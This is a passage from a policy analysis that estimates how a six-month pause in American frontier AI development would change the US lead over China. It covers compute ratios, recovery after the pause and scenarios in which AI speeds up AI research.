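The backward-looking lag, which is the figure most analysts publish, is still seven months at the end of the stop, when the best Chinese model matches what American laboratories had one month before the stop began. A government that watched only this figure would think it had not lost any of its lead. But the forward-looking lag, the time China still needs to draw level, is only one month. The remaining gap of 1.2 points is only slightly larger than the one-point gap that Epoch has treated as a tie.

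A six-month pause would therefore leave the US almost no lead in first access, and it would give safety work much less time than Amodei wants. The US would keep its full advantage in economic and military weight, and during the pause it could run 12 times as much AI as China, up from eight. If it also stopped adding chips for those six months, its advantage in total compute would fall to 4.6 to one. The effect on deployment could come later, because customers might start to move to cheaper Chinese models once the difference in quality had nearly gone.

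The remaining lead could be more or less than a month. The one-month estimate assumes that laboratories can resume where they left off. If they had to restart training and needed three months, China would lead for about two. But the chips bought during the stop would let the US catch up faster afterwards. If chip stocks triple and algorithms improve fourfold each year, chips account for 44% of the growth in effective compute. American laboratories could then recover about two and a half of the lost months by training on their larger stock.

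Chinese progress might also slow during the stop, because some of it comes from American models. *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing in the US could slow the development of open models elsewhere and preserve the lead, though it calls this speculation. If half of Chinese progress depended on new American models, China would make only three months' progress during the stop, and the US would keep a four-month lead. That is probably too optimistic for the first few months, when Chinese developers could still distil the American models already released.

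### If AI is speeding up AI research

The example changes most if AI has started to accelerate research, and the direction of the change depends on whose research it accelerates. The next table repeats the six-month stop with a normal pace of 14 ECI points a year and an accelerated pace of 28.

| Whose research has accelerated | Gap at the start | China's gain during the stop | Forward-looking lag afterwards |
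|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8 points | 7 points | 1 month |
| Only American, before the stop | 16 points | 7 points | 8 months |
| Both, before the stop | 16 points | 14 points | 1 month |
| Only Chinese, as the stop begins | 8 points | 14 points | None: China leads after 3.5 months |

If only American research has accelerated, a seven-month lead represents twice as much ability as before, and China would need 14 months to make it up. The US could then stop for six months and still be eight months ahead, compared with seven now by the usual count. The last row shows the danger that Thiessen and Brose describe. Even without doubling its pace, China would overtake the US before the six months were over if its research ran more than a sixth faster than before.

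The compute gap makes a sudden Chinese doubling less likely, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and China has an eighth as many as the US. This is why Parrack expects a compute advantage to become more valuable as models improve. But Chinese developers can use American models for their research, as Anthropic says they already do, so stopping new American research wouldn't by itself keep China from speeding up. Stolen weights would help China more, because it could then run AI researchers as good as the American ones, though still relatively few of them.

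Even if China went ahead, the US might be able to recover. In the last row, China would be 5.8 points ahead after six months, which equals two and a half months of progress at its faster pace. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, American research would run 2.8 times as fast as China's when their models were equally good, and would close that gap in under two months. The permanent loss Brose describes would require China's better models to speed up its research more than America's extra chips speed up American research. That could happen if each new generation of AI were much better at research than the last, and current evidence doesn't rule this out.

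A safe slowdown would therefore depend on learning quickly whether Chinese research was accelerating. Published benchmarks cover released models, which can be months behind those inside the laboratories. IFP recommends that intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development and develop ways to monitor compute without the other country's cooperation. With such information, the US could slow down for a few weeks at a time and resume if China sped up, instead of committing in advance to a six-month slowdown.
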